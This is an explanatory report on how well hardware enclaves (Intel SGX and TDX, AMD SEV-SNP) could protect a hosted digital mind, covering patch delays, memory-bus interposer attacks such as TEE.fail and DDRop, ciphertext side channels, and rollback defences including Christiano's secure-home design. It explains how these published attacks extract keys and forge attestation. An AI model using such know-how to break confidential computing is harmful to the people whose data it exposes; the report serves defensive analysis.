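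The vendor then has to give verifiers a way to recognise repaired machines. For SGX, Intel uses a scheme much like AMD's versioned keys. It raises the security version number that the processor uses to derive its keys, issues new attestation keys to updated machines and classes the others as out of date.

Between "trusted" and "out of date", Intel's service can also report that the machine needs a different setting, such as hyperthreading turned off, or that the enclave's program needs its own protection against a flaw. The verifier has to decide which of these answers to accept. For a mind, the verifier would need to know whether the mind's program was compiled with the right barriers, which the microcode version can't show.

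The microcode update reaches machines slowly. A processor loses the update whenever it loses power, so the machine has to load it again each time it starts. An operating system can do this, but SGX derives its keys before the operating system runs and treats the operating system as untrusted. Intel therefore sends the update to motherboard makers, who add it to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. A faulty BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so each maker has to test the update on each of its products. Then someone usually has to install it by hand.

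### What the repairs cost in speed

Clearing caches and buffers makes the processor fetch the same data again, and turning off hyperthreading halves the number of programs each core can run at once. According to WordDisk, researchers expected after Foreshadow that cloud companies might lose a significant part of their computing power, though people using their own computers were unlikely to notice a difference.

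The slowdown can be much greater for particular programs. The researchers who discovered load value injection warned that the necessary barriers could slow an enclave's computation by up to 19 times. For Downfall, Intel estimated a slowdown of up to 50% for programs that make heavy use of the affected vector instructions. A mind slowed 19 times would take 19 days to do one day's thinking. Its owner might be tempted to leave the barriers out, and the mind might agree.

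### How late the repairs arrive

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay in patching six well-known SGX flaws by recording when six motherboard makers posted the BIOS updates. On average, the makers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to release updates for half of their products. Many owners probably installed the updates later than that or not at all. The study covered motherboards sold to many kinds of customer, and a large cloud company with its own engineers might be faster.

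Van Schaik and colleagues then attacked two commercial systems. One, SECRET, is a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions) that uses SGX to keep the contents of its users' contracts private. Its market value in October 2022 was about $150 million. All the enclaves on the network derived their decryption keys from one shared 32-byte secret. ÆPIC Leak and a related flaw were already public, but Intel had not finished changing the version and keys, so vulnerable machines could still join. The researchers registered one server and extracted the shared secret. They could then have decrypted the internal state of every contract on the network, but they tested this only on their own transactions.

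So one vulnerable machine was enough to expose the users of every other machine, including those on fully repaired hardware. A hosting service would have the same weakness if all its minds' enclaves shared a key. Because a blockchain keeps its old encrypted records, the stolen secret could also decrypt data from before the attack. Encrypted backups of a mind would be exposed in the same way if their key leaked years later.

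The other system was PowerDVD, which plays high-definition films and uses SGX to hide the decryption keys from the viewer. Its developers accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date, presumably because rejecting them would have locked out paying customers. Van Schaik and colleagues could therefore use Foreshadow, which Intel had fixed in 2018, to extract attestation keys from an old machine and then obtain the keys that protect the films. They also built an emulator that runs an enclave's program on an ordinary machine and uses stolen keys to pass attestation, as a host might do to deceive a mind.

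Both failures came from a choice that any mind's verifier would also face. It could refuse every machine without the latest repair, which might leave the mind with nowhere to run for weeks, or accept the risk and keep the mind running. Suspending the mind on the vulnerable machine would not be safe either, since Foreshadow could read an enclave that wasn't running. The mind's encrypted state would have to move elsewhere, and the old machine would have to erase its copy of the key. If the host is the adversary, nobody can be sure that it didn't read the key first.

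The host also decides when to install updates. A verifier can refuse to release a key to an outdated machine, but it can't take back a key it released before a flaw became known.

### The dates for SKYFALL

AMD had to repair SKYFALL after it had already repaired the Transient Scheduler Attacks, so the timeline starts with the earlier disclosure:

- 8 July 2025: AMD discloses the Transient Scheduler Attacks. Its repairs leave the gap that SKYFALL later uses.
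- Before 12 August 2026: the SKYFALL researchers report the new attack to AMD.
- 12 August 2026: AMD dates its new microcode.
- The week of 13 November 2026: the researchers publish the attack.
- November 2026: AMD plans to send server makers the firmware that contains the repair.
- Afterwards: server makers release BIOS updates, and hosts install them.

A machine with all of AMD's published repairs was still vulnerable for the 400 days between the first and third of these dates. Another three months passed between the microcode's date and publication. Researchers and vendors keep a flaw secret during such periods so that attackers don't learn of it before a repair is ready. This secrecy is reasonable, but it would leave a mind with no warning and its verifier with no reason to reject the machine.

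The Hacker News reports that AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker. If those makers are as slow as the ones in the SGX study, half of their products will have an update by about 4 January 2027, 145 days after the microcode's date. Any delay by the host would add to that. The estimate is rough because the study measured different companies and Intel's chips.

The first stage is better documented for Foreshadow. The KU Leuven team reported the flaw on 3 January 2018, Intel's microcode fix followed in the second quarter, and the public learned of the flaw in August. A fix within about six months is quick for a processor, but anyone who found the flaw independently had more than seven months to use it in secret.

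### Do new chips end the problem?

After Foreshadow, Intel held that the real solution was to replace the processors. WordDisk quotes the company as promising hardware changes starting with its next generation of server chips, code-named Cascade Lake. The Foreshadow researchers partly supported this view. In a passage quoted by the security company Anjuna, they described the flaw as a bug in how Intel had built the chip and said it did not undermine the design of SGX or of enclaves in general.

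New chips remove known flaws. The table covers four families of Intel chips, using data from van Schaik and colleagues, and gives the quarter in which Intel released a microcode fix.

| Attack | Skylake (2015) | Whiskey Lake (2019) | Comet Lake (2020) | Rocket Lake (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Q2 2018 | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| CacheOut | Q2 2020 | Q2 2020 | Immune | Immune |
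| ÆPIC Leak | Immune | Immune | Immune | Q4 2022 |
| Downfall | No repair | Q3 2023 | Q3 2023 | Q3 2023 |

The full survey lists eight flaws or groups of flaws that leak an enclave's data. Seven affected Skylake but only three affected Rocket Lake, so buying a newer chip was worthwhile. However, Rocket Lake was also vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, which did not affect older chips, and a Rocket Lake server leaked SECRET's keys. Newer chips also tend to look better in such surveys because researchers have had less time to study them.

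Old chips may never get a fix. Skylake was no longer supported when Downfall was disclosed, so Intel didn't patch those chips. A mind hosted on a Skylake machine would have had to move or stay exposed permanently.

New flaws were still appearing in 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes Branch Target Reuse, a new form of Spectre that appeared more than eight years after the original. It targets web browsers, operating systems and the software that runs some programming languages. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three side-channel flaws in Turin, AMD's latest generation of server chips (The Hacker News, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). Customers had to update their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines. Neither report concerns an attack on an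 enclave, but SgxPectre shows how a flaw in ordinary software can carry over to one.

Some newly reported flaws are variants of known ones. Researchers using TREVEX, a tool that searches processors for speculative-execution leaks, reported a way to inject false values into the vector registers of AMD chips. AMD replied that this was a variant of a flaw it had listed in 2021. That may be correct, but it also suggests that not everyone had worked out all the ways to trigger the flaw from the original description.

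The number of repairs is itself a burden. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 security notices covering over 200 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Most of the flaws would not affect a mind in an enclave, but some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some repairs were not yet available. Someone acting for the mind would have to read such notices every month and decide when to move it.

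A different chip design could protect enclaves better. Van Schaik and colleagues cite Sanctum, an academic design that clears or divides every resource an enclave shares with other programs, whether or not anyone has found a leak in it. They also suggest letting programmers forbid the operating system from moving an enclave's most sensitive pages in and out of memory, which would make several of these attacks much harder to aim. Both measures would leave less memory and cache for other programs on the machine. Intel has instead added protections to SGX one at a time, as researchers published each attack.

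## Protecting encrypted memory from physical access

Even a processor with no speculative-execution flaws would have to keep most of a mind's data outside the chip, in memory modules that anyone who opens the server can reach. Encryption hides the values stored there, but it does not by itself let the processor detect when someone has changed the data (integrity) or put back an old copy (freshness).

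Encryption also leaves memory addresses readable. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the addresses sent between a processor and its memory and worked out in detail which data an enclave was using. They could see only the requests that missed the chip's caches. A host can get similar information from page faults and cache timing without opening the case, so for a digital mind the more serious question is what an attacker can learn from the encrypted data itself.

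### The integrity tree in early SGX

The first SGX chips provided secrecy, integrity and freshness, though only for a small memory. As *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) explains, they used a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret key. In simplified form, the checksum for one piece of memory was

$$t = \text{MAC}_K(\text{data},\ \text{address},\ c)$$

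where $K$ is a key inside the chip and $c$ is a counter that goes up with every write. If someone alters the data, the checksum no longer matches. If someone restores old data together with its old checksum, the check still fails, because the counter has moved on.

The counters also need protection, but there are too many to keep on the chip. SGX stored them in ordinary memory with checksums and counters of their own, protected those counters in the same way, and repeated this up to a root small enough to stay on the chip. An attacker could restore an old copy of everything outside the chip but could not reach the root.

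This integrity tree became a problem when Intel brought SGX to large servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first published in March 2021, explain that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. Three more levels would give only $8^3 = 512$ times as much, so the tree would have needed four. The processor may have to fetch several levels of the tree to check a single read, and programs that used a lot of SGX memory were already slow for this reason. The tree also takes up space. If each block covers eight blocks on the level below, the whole tree needs about

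$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{512} + \dots = \frac{1}{7}$$

of the memory it protects, or roughly 140 gigabytes for a terabyte.

Intel dropped the tree, and according to *SecScale* (2024), its server chips from 2021 used AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that is faster and covers far more memory but does not guarantee freshness. To keep the host's software out, Intel added the one-bit tag that marks enclave data. It also had to prevent aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same physical location, because an attacker could use the second address to bypass the checks on the first. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware that could detect aliases within enclave memory while the machine was running, so trusted firmware checks for them once, at start-up.

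Intel's own comparison lists the server version of SGX as protecting integrity and freshness against software attacks but not against attacks on the hardware. Anyone who read it in 2021 could have predicted the kind of attack that followed, though perhaps not how little it would cost.

### What repeated ciphertext reveals

The encryption that replaced the tree is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted text). AMD's SEV has the same property. As *Cipherfix* describes it, SEV encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and each block's ciphertext is

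$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $P$ is the block's contents, $E_K$ is the cipher, $\oplus$ combines two numbers bit by bit, and $T_a$ is a number derived from the address $a$ and a random seed chosen when the machine starts. Until the next restart, the only thing that can change in this formula for a given address is $P$.

Suppose a mind's software records whether the mind has just recognised a face. It writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, always in the same block, and fills the rest of the block with zeros. A host that could watch this block might see the following (the ciphertexts are invented and shortened):

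| Moment | Value written | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9C41 |
| 2 | 0 | 9C41 |
| 3 | 1 | E07B |
| 4 | 0 | 9C41 |
| 5 | 1 | E07B |

The host can't decrypt anything, but it can tell that the block held the same value at moments 3 and 5. If it showed the mind a photograph of a close friend at moment 3, it can guess that E07B means recognition, and so that the mind also recognised somebody at moment 5. This works because the block has only two possible values. A block of random data would almost never repeat, so its ciphertext would reveal very little.

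Data-oblivious code doesn't prevent this leak and sometimes creates it. Cryptographic programs often have to swap two values if a secret bit is 1 and leave them alone if it is 0. To hide the bit from anyone watching memory accesses, careful programmers write both values back in either case. But the ciphertext changes if the values were swapped and stays the same if they weren't, so an attacker can learn the bit by comparing the ciphertext before and after. Researchers used this method to extract keys from well-written constant-time programs in SEV-SNP machines. *Zebrafix* (2025) gives the general rule that the ciphertext changes between two writes to one address if and only if the data does.

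This weakens the suggestion to update every neuron of an emulated brain at every step. The ciphertext of a neuron at rest might stay the same while that of an active neuron changed, so the host would again see which parts of the brain were active. The designer could avoid this by storing a value that changes at every step alongside each neuron's state, which would take extra memory, but nobody has tested the scheme with or without this change.

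### Hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor

On older AMD chips, the hypervisor could read the ciphertext directly, so these attacks needed no equipment. AMD responded by adding a feature called ciphertext hiding. According to Asad and colleagues, a virtual machine on a current chip can require this feature, but the leak remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off. A mind's verifier should therefore insist on ciphertext hiding. Neither this feature nor its equivalent in TDX stops someone who connects equipment to the memory itself.

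### Five physical attacks

Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic researchers published five attacks on the connection between server processors and their memory. All five also require control of the server's software, which a host already has. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module, and current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
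|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | One visit to a memory module | Broke attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | Interposer on a DDR4 module | Read and changed SGX enclave memory; falsified attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Interposer on a DDR4 module, with recording equipment | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer on a DDR5 module, with recording equipment | Extracted attestation keys for SGX and TDX; extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP machine; undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation |
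| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One short visit to fit an interposer on a DDR5 module | Read a TDX machine's memory; forged TDX attestation; also worked against SGX and SEV-SNP |

The BadRAM attack exploits the small chip on every memory module that reports the module's size when the machine starts, so it needs no interposer. If that chip overstates the size, the processor assigns addresses to memory that doesn't exist, and these aliases lead to the same memory locations as genuine addresses. De Meulemeester (2025) notes in *BadRAM* that Intel's server chips already checked for aliases and that AMD has since added a check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity and lists cases in which an attacker wouldn't have to open the machine, such as when a module lets the operating system rewrite its size report.

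Battering RAM evaded these checks with an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and creates aliases afterwards, when the checks have stopped (Keysight, 2025). Intel's engineers had described this gap in 2021. On SGX, the attackers could read and write enclave memory in plain text. All SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so an attacker's own enclave can decrypt data it copies from a victim's. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, which probably explains why the attackers could only falsify attestation there. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability.

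WireTap observes memory traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built its interposer partly from second-hand electronics and slowed the memory down so that old equipment could keep up. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting a machine's attestation key takes under 45 minutes.

### What TEE.fail reached

The same researchers then moved to DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They note that earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated recording equipment.

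Their main target was the Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To sign something, this enclave fills a small table with precalculated numbers, then chooses entries from it using a few bits of a secret number at a time. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and compared later ciphertexts with it to see which entries the enclave had chosen. One signature was enough to recover the signing key. The machine was fully updated and Intel's service listed it as trusted, so any reports they forged with the key would appear to come from a secure machine.

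A TDX server needs at least eight DDR5 modules, which together have 16 channels, and the equipment could monitor only one channel at a time. The attackers therefore changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the monitored channel. A host that used this method on a digital mind would see only a small part of its memory at once, but could choose which part.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL on a current-generation AMD machine running SEV-SNP, even though the OpenSSL code was constant-time and the machine used ciphertext hiding.

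They also tested the attack against software that people were already using:

- BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain in TDX machines and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users, without being caught.
- dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running programs in TDX. The researchers ran two applications built on it, a notebook for programmers and a chat interface for a language model, with no protection at all while both appeared to be in enclaves.
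- SECRET, the blockchain that had already lost its shared key to ÆPIC Leak. This time, the attackers took a private key directly from SECRET's own enclave and used it to obtain the shared key, without forging any attestation.

The chat interface is the closest of these to a hosted mind. Users would have seen valid attestation for both the main processor and an Nvidia GPU while the operator could read everything. The attackers could present the attestation report of a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU's protection. CyberInsider reports that the researchers notified Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the operators of the affected services between April and August 2025.

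### Making the processor read old data

DDRop attacks freshness. When the processor writes a new value to memory, the interposer stops the write from taking effect, so the old value remains. The processor later reads the old value and decrypts it without detecting a problem, because it was valid when it was written.

Servers normally detect failed writes, but DDRop introduces an error that makes the memory module reject the write command, then blocks the warning the module sends back. DDRop's interposer runs at the full speed of DDR5, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the parts at $159 per system when building ten. That excludes development and assembly, but they have published the board designs and firmware, so others won't have to repeat most of the development.

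An earlier attack called *CacheWarp* had a similar effect on AMD's enclaves using only software. It interrupted a virtual machine and discarded changes in the processor's cache before they reached memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues targeted one kind of write, because dropping writes at random would probably just crash a program. When a TDX virtual machine needs more room for its page tables, Intel's trusted module first fills the new page with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker can set up in advance as false entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server, including the memory where the TDX module keeps its records about other virtual machines.

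One of those records contains the setting for debug mode, in which the host may read a virtual machine's memory. The victim's record uses a different encryption key, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts to noise, which has an even chance of switching debug mode on. If each attempt is independent, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 87.5% after three. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plain text and restore the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

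For a mind, this would be far worse than a side channel. The host would have everything in the mind's memory, probably including the key to its disk, without having to infer thoughts from patterns or read a few bytes at a time.

### What Intel's two integrity modes prevent

TDX uses logical integrity by default and offers cryptographic integrity as an option. Logical integrity relies on a one-bit tag, which keeps out the host's ordinary software but doesn't show which virtual machine the data belongs to. Cryptographic integrity adds a checksum made with the virtual machine's own key, so the processor can detect data that another virtual machine has written. The checksum has no counter, however, so an old value with its old checksum still passes.

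| Attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Host's software tries to read or change enclave memory directly | Prevented | Prevented |
| DDRop turns on a victim's debug mode | Not prevented | Prevented |
| DDRop forges the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Someone compares repeated ciphertext on the memory connection | Not prevented | Not prevented |

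The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the researchers read a victim's memory and changed its debug mode only under logical integrity. An Intel advisory quoted on the discussion site Hacker News recommends cryptographic integrity as extra protection against aliasing and lists it as available on fifth-generation Xeon chips and on Xeon 6 chips with performance cores.

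A mind should insist on cryptographic integrity, but the third row of the table shows why this optional mode might protect it only until it next has to restart or move. The host could assign the measurement of the mind's genuine software to a virtual machine with a back door. At the next restart or move, the verifier could then send the host the key to the mind's stored state, as with a stolen signing key.

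### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD kept physical attacks out of scope after TEE.fail. Intel acknowledged that the work extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation for now. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm the vendors were right to exclude physical access.

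They do confirm that the hardware can't withstand it. Customers may not have understood this, because companies sell enclaves as protection from the operator, who has possession of the machine. Johnson and colleagues themselves wrote that cloud companies would like to tell customers "we'll host your workloads, but you don't have to trust us". De Meulemeester and colleagues make this their main point in reply. They add that DDRop needs only one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker can do everything through software. An employee or contractor could make that visit, someone could fit the interposer before the server is delivered, or a state could order access.

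The vendors' boundary is also hard to apply. Asad and colleagues describe a trust model that excludes attacks on running hardware but treats as untrusted any technician who can touch a machine while it is off. Technicians normally install and remove memory modules while a server is off. An untrusted technician could therefore fit an interposer that does nothing until the machine is running, when it becomes part of an attack the model excludes.

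The vendors' assumption that machines sit in a guarded data centre fits blockchain networks especially badly. Chuang and colleagues point out that many of these networks let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

### When the host owns the building

A mind whose host owns the building is in much the same position as the users of such a network. The host can open the server whenever it likes, work on it for as long as it needs, and control the cameras and the visitor log. The equipment costs $159, which is less than many memory modules. A host that couldn't justify months of single-stepping might decide that a full copy of the mind's memory is worth that price and some skilled work.

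The published experiments cover ordinary virtual machines, so it is an inference that the attacks would work on a digital mind. The inference is fairly safe for DDRop, which changes the page tables and debug settings around a program and doesn't depend on what the program does. TEE.fail's method of reading data would transfer less well, because it works only when values repeat and the attacker knows what they mean.

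Unlike a side channel, an interposer involves a circuit board that an inspector could find. Inspections would have to be unannounced, since the host could remove the board in minutes, and they couldn't undo a theft that had already happened.

Updates are unlikely to help existing machines. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption engine through microcode. Anyone choosing where to run a digital mind today should assume that a determined host with physical access can defeat the enclave, and look for a way to keep the host away from the hardware.

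### Reducing the risk

The most practical step is to put the server in a guarded building that the host doesn't control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks and lists of known processors for this purpose. This slows the server only slightly, but it replaces trust in the host with trust in the guards and the building's owner. It would help a mind most if those people answered to someone other than the host, and it would help against a state only if the state couldn't give them orders.

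Tamper detection could make the server erase its keys when someone opens it. Hardware security modules, the small sealed computers that banks use to guard keys, already do this, though they are expensive. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. This may stop people from probing a chip directly, but an interposer sits between the chip and its memory, so a server would need a protected enclosure around both. Every memory replacement would then be a security event, and a false alarm could cut a mind off from its keys.

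Putting memory inside the chip package would remove the exposed connection. De Meulemeester lists this as one of two principled solutions, but notes that it is inflexible and limits the size of the memory. GPUs such as the H100 already have about 80 gigabytes of such memory each, enough for a smaller language model. An emulated human brain with 86 billion neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron and four bytes per connection would need about 1,700 terabytes for the connections alone, or the memory of more than 20,000 such GPUs. The links between the GPUs would then need protecting instead.

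Soldering the modules to the circuit board is cheaper but weaker. One commenter on Schneier's post expects somebody already has a device that clips onto soldered chips. Another points out that a remote verifier has no good way to confirm the memory is soldered.

The other principled solution is strong cryptography, which in practice means bringing back something like the integrity tree that De Meulemeester says Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. A tree would stop DDRop and the aliasing attacks, and a counter mixed into the encryption would stop ciphertext from repeating. The drawbacks would be the slower memory and lost space that made Intel give up the tree. A compromise might protect a few hundred megabytes this way and leave the rest as it is. That would keep a mind's disk key and signing keys safe, but most of its thoughts would still pass through ordinary encrypted memory.

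Until chips change, programmers can hide repeated values themselves. A comment on Schneier's post quotes a suggestion from the TEE.fail researchers to store a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that each 16-byte block is different every time the program writes it. This doubles the memory needed, and the program must also update the counters as it runs. The counters should defeat the dictionary that TEE.fail relied on, but they would not help against DDRop, which doesn't rely on comparing ciphertexts.

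## Preventing a mind from being copied or rewound

A host that can't read a mind's saved state may still be able to start it, because an old encrypted backup decrypts just as well as a new one. The host could rewind the mind to an earlier backup, or run that backup alongside the current version. Doing either would harm the mind directly. It would also weaken the mind's privacy, because the host could repeat the same moment and learn more than it would from observing it once.

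### What repetition gives the host

People under questioning notice when the same subject keeps coming up, but a mind restored to the same saved state before each attempt would remember none of the earlier ones. The host could change the wording or pose as a friend until one attempt worked.

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes the same attack on a simpler secret. The messaging app Signal lets users back up their keys under a short PIN, and an enclave counts wrong guesses so nobody can try every PIN. A dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the enclave, restore the old count and guess again.

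Repetition also removes noise from side channels. Suppose a measurement gives one secret bit wrongly 30% of the time. If the host repeats the moment 21 times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only when at least 11 of the measurements are wrong:

$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{21-k}\approx 0.026$$

Repetition cuts the error from 30% to about 2.6% if the errors are independent. Errors caused by interference from other programs may be nearly independent, but repetition would not help a method that misreads the same bit every time.

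A host can also spread an attack over many runs to avoid detection. Some defences monitor for unusual interruptions or cache misses. Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2022), in *On the Challenges of Detecting Side-Channel Attacks in SGX*, evaded them by extracting as little as one bit per run. The attack added as little as one interruption, or about 40 cache misses, to each run, and in the best case it recovered a complete cryptographic key. A rewound mind would be even less able to notice such an attack, because it would forget each run.

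A host can make part of a program run repeatedly without restarting the program. In *MicroScope*, Skarlatos, Yan and colleagues did this by combining page faults with speculative execution. Before a page fault takes effect, the processor has already started on the instructions that follow. If the host leaves the page missing, the program tries again and the same instructions run again, as often as the host likes. From a single run of the program, the researchers could tell whether it had performed two divisions or two multiplications. Out of 10,000 timings, 64 were unusually slow with the divisions and 4 with the multiplications.

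In a microarchitectural replay attack, the host makes the processor repeat a short stretch of instructions without restarting the program. Counting how often the program starts therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but the host can't use the repetition to ask the mind something new. Researchers tested the attack on an Intel server chip without SGX, under conditions they considered equivalent. *Selectively Delaying Instructions to Prevent Microarchitectural Replay Attacks* (2021) proposes a defence inside the processor.

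### Christiano's secure home

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a defence against copying and rewinding in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). He argued that a digital person would want to control its surroundings and sensations and to have a single timeline, meaning that nobody could duplicate or rewind it without permission.

To give the person control, he imagined a virtual home where the person decides every detail. Visitors can send messages, but the person chooses whether and how to hear them. The person can visit worlds that other people run and quickly retreat from them, store things privately, and pause for as long as it likes. Nobody else can change its mental state directly.

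Cryptography would protect the home. Christiano suggested indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but, ideally, nobody can see how it works inside. The person would scramble itself and its home together, then try to destroy every unprotected copy. Since a mind runs for a long time, the scrambled program would be a controller that advances it one step at a time:

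1. Check that the saved state carries the controller's own signature.
2. Decrypt the state with a key hidden inside the scrambled program.
3. Run the mind and its home forward one step, using the latest input from outside.
4. Encrypt and sign the new state, and give it to the host with any message the mind wants to send.

The host stores the mind's state but can't read or edit it. The host can still stop the mind, copy it, or restore an earlier state and supply a different input. Christiano wrote that an ordinary computer can't prevent this by itself. He worried that an attacker could try a billion inputs on one snapshot and would need only one that caught the person off guard.

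### A device that counts and signs

His remedy was a small tamper-resistant device with a secret signing key and a counter $k$. When the host submits an input $x$, the device signs the pair $(x, k)$ and adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the signature is valid and the signed $k$ matches the step the mind has reached.

Suppose the host saves the mind at step 500 and asks question A. The device signs (A, 500), and its counter moves to 501. The host then restores the saved state to ask question B instead. The restored mind needs an input numbered 500, but the device can only give B the number 501 or higher, so the controller rejects B.

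To make a copy on purpose, the mind would accept the public key of another device, preferably one the manufacturer had vouched for. A trusted person elsewhere could also take the device's place, but every new input would then require a message to that person and a reply.

An enclave has to hide everything the mind thinks, but Christiano's device only has to count correctly and protect one key. It never needs to read the mind's thoughts, and it doesn't read the inputs either if they are encrypted. Its program could be short enough for experts to make data-oblivious and check by hand, and could run in a sealed module like the ones banks use.

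Christiano also described a version with even simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. Before each step, the controller hashes the new input, together with a list of 100 devices for the following step, into a string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the host must obtain from one of the current devices. A different input would give a different string, so the host would need both secrets from at least one device. Each device works only once, so a mind that received one input a minute would use up 144,000 devices a day.

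A third version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer. Christiano gave the idea at least an 85% chance of working, but said it needed further research and would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the whole home.

He acknowledged that the cryptography might turn out to be weak, and that an attacker could send the home trillions of malicious messages in search of a bug or persuade the person to hand over their own code. In 2021 he guessed that the slowdown from obfuscation was closer to ten billion times than to ten. He thought that obfuscating only the controller, and protecting the rest with methods that need less computation, might reduce the total slowdown to a factor of 2, though 10 or 10,000 also seemed plausible to him. He expected that most digital people would never have this protection.

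### Using an enclave instead of obfuscation

An enclave could replace the obfuscation, since it runs at nearly full speed, but the counter would then also have to prevent the host from repeating old steps. Christiano's device stops a new input from reaching an old state, but the host could still repeat an old step exactly by reusing the signed input it had kept. Under obfuscation, the host would learn nothing from this, although the mind would live through the moment again. In an enclave, each repetition would give the host another side-channel recording, and the majority vote requires only repeated recordings.

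The enclave could prevent this by choosing a random number whenever it starts and asking the device to sign it with the current count. It would refuse to run a state saved at step 500 if the signed count was 501. But an accidental crash at the wrong moment would leave the mind unable to restart. Nobody has built such a system for a mind, so this is an inference from the two designs.

Existing systems mostly count saved states instead of inputs. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A program hashes all its stored data, combines the hash with the value of a hardware counter that can only go up, and signs the combination. When it restarts, it rejects any saved state whose value differs from the counter's.

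For a mind, this would leave a gap between saves. The host could repeatedly ask a question, crash the machine before the mind next saved itself, and restart from the latest save, which would pass the check. Signing each input together with a single-use number would close the gap, because the first question would have used up its number.

### What happened to SGX's counters

The first SGX machines had built-in counters, but they were slow and wore out. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds for each increase, and *CRISP* (2024) lists 80 to 250 milliseconds and a life of about 1.05 million writes. Continuous use at those speeds would wear out a counter in one to three days, while a mind that saved itself once a minute would wear one out in two years.

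Intel then withdrew SGX's monotonic counters. In reply to a forum question from Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, an Intel support employee explained that the counters depended on a management engine found in personal computers but in almost no servers. Servers were SGX's biggest market, so Intel dropped the feature everywhere, for commercial rather than security reasons. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, still listed support on Windows 10 but no longer on Linux.

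The newer technologies, TDX and SEV-SNP, have no such counter, as Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) confirm in *CVM-Store*. Many computers have a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that can provide one, but according to *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, it takes hundreds of milliseconds per operation and might wear out within days.

### Two copies at once

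A counter on saved states doesn't necessarily prevent copying. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes a host that starts two enclaves from the same state $S_0$, then sends inputs $I_1$ and $I_2$ to one and $I_3$ to the other. The enclaves end in different states, both valid. If they hosted a mind, one copy could spend the day with its friends while the other spent it with an interrogator.

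Briongos and Soriente ran two copies of BI-SGX, a program for computing on private data, after adding a counter to it as other researchers had recommended. They let both copies raise the counter before either read it, so both read the same number and stored different data under it. Christiano's device avoids this problem because it numbers and signs each input in one operation, so two inputs never share a number.

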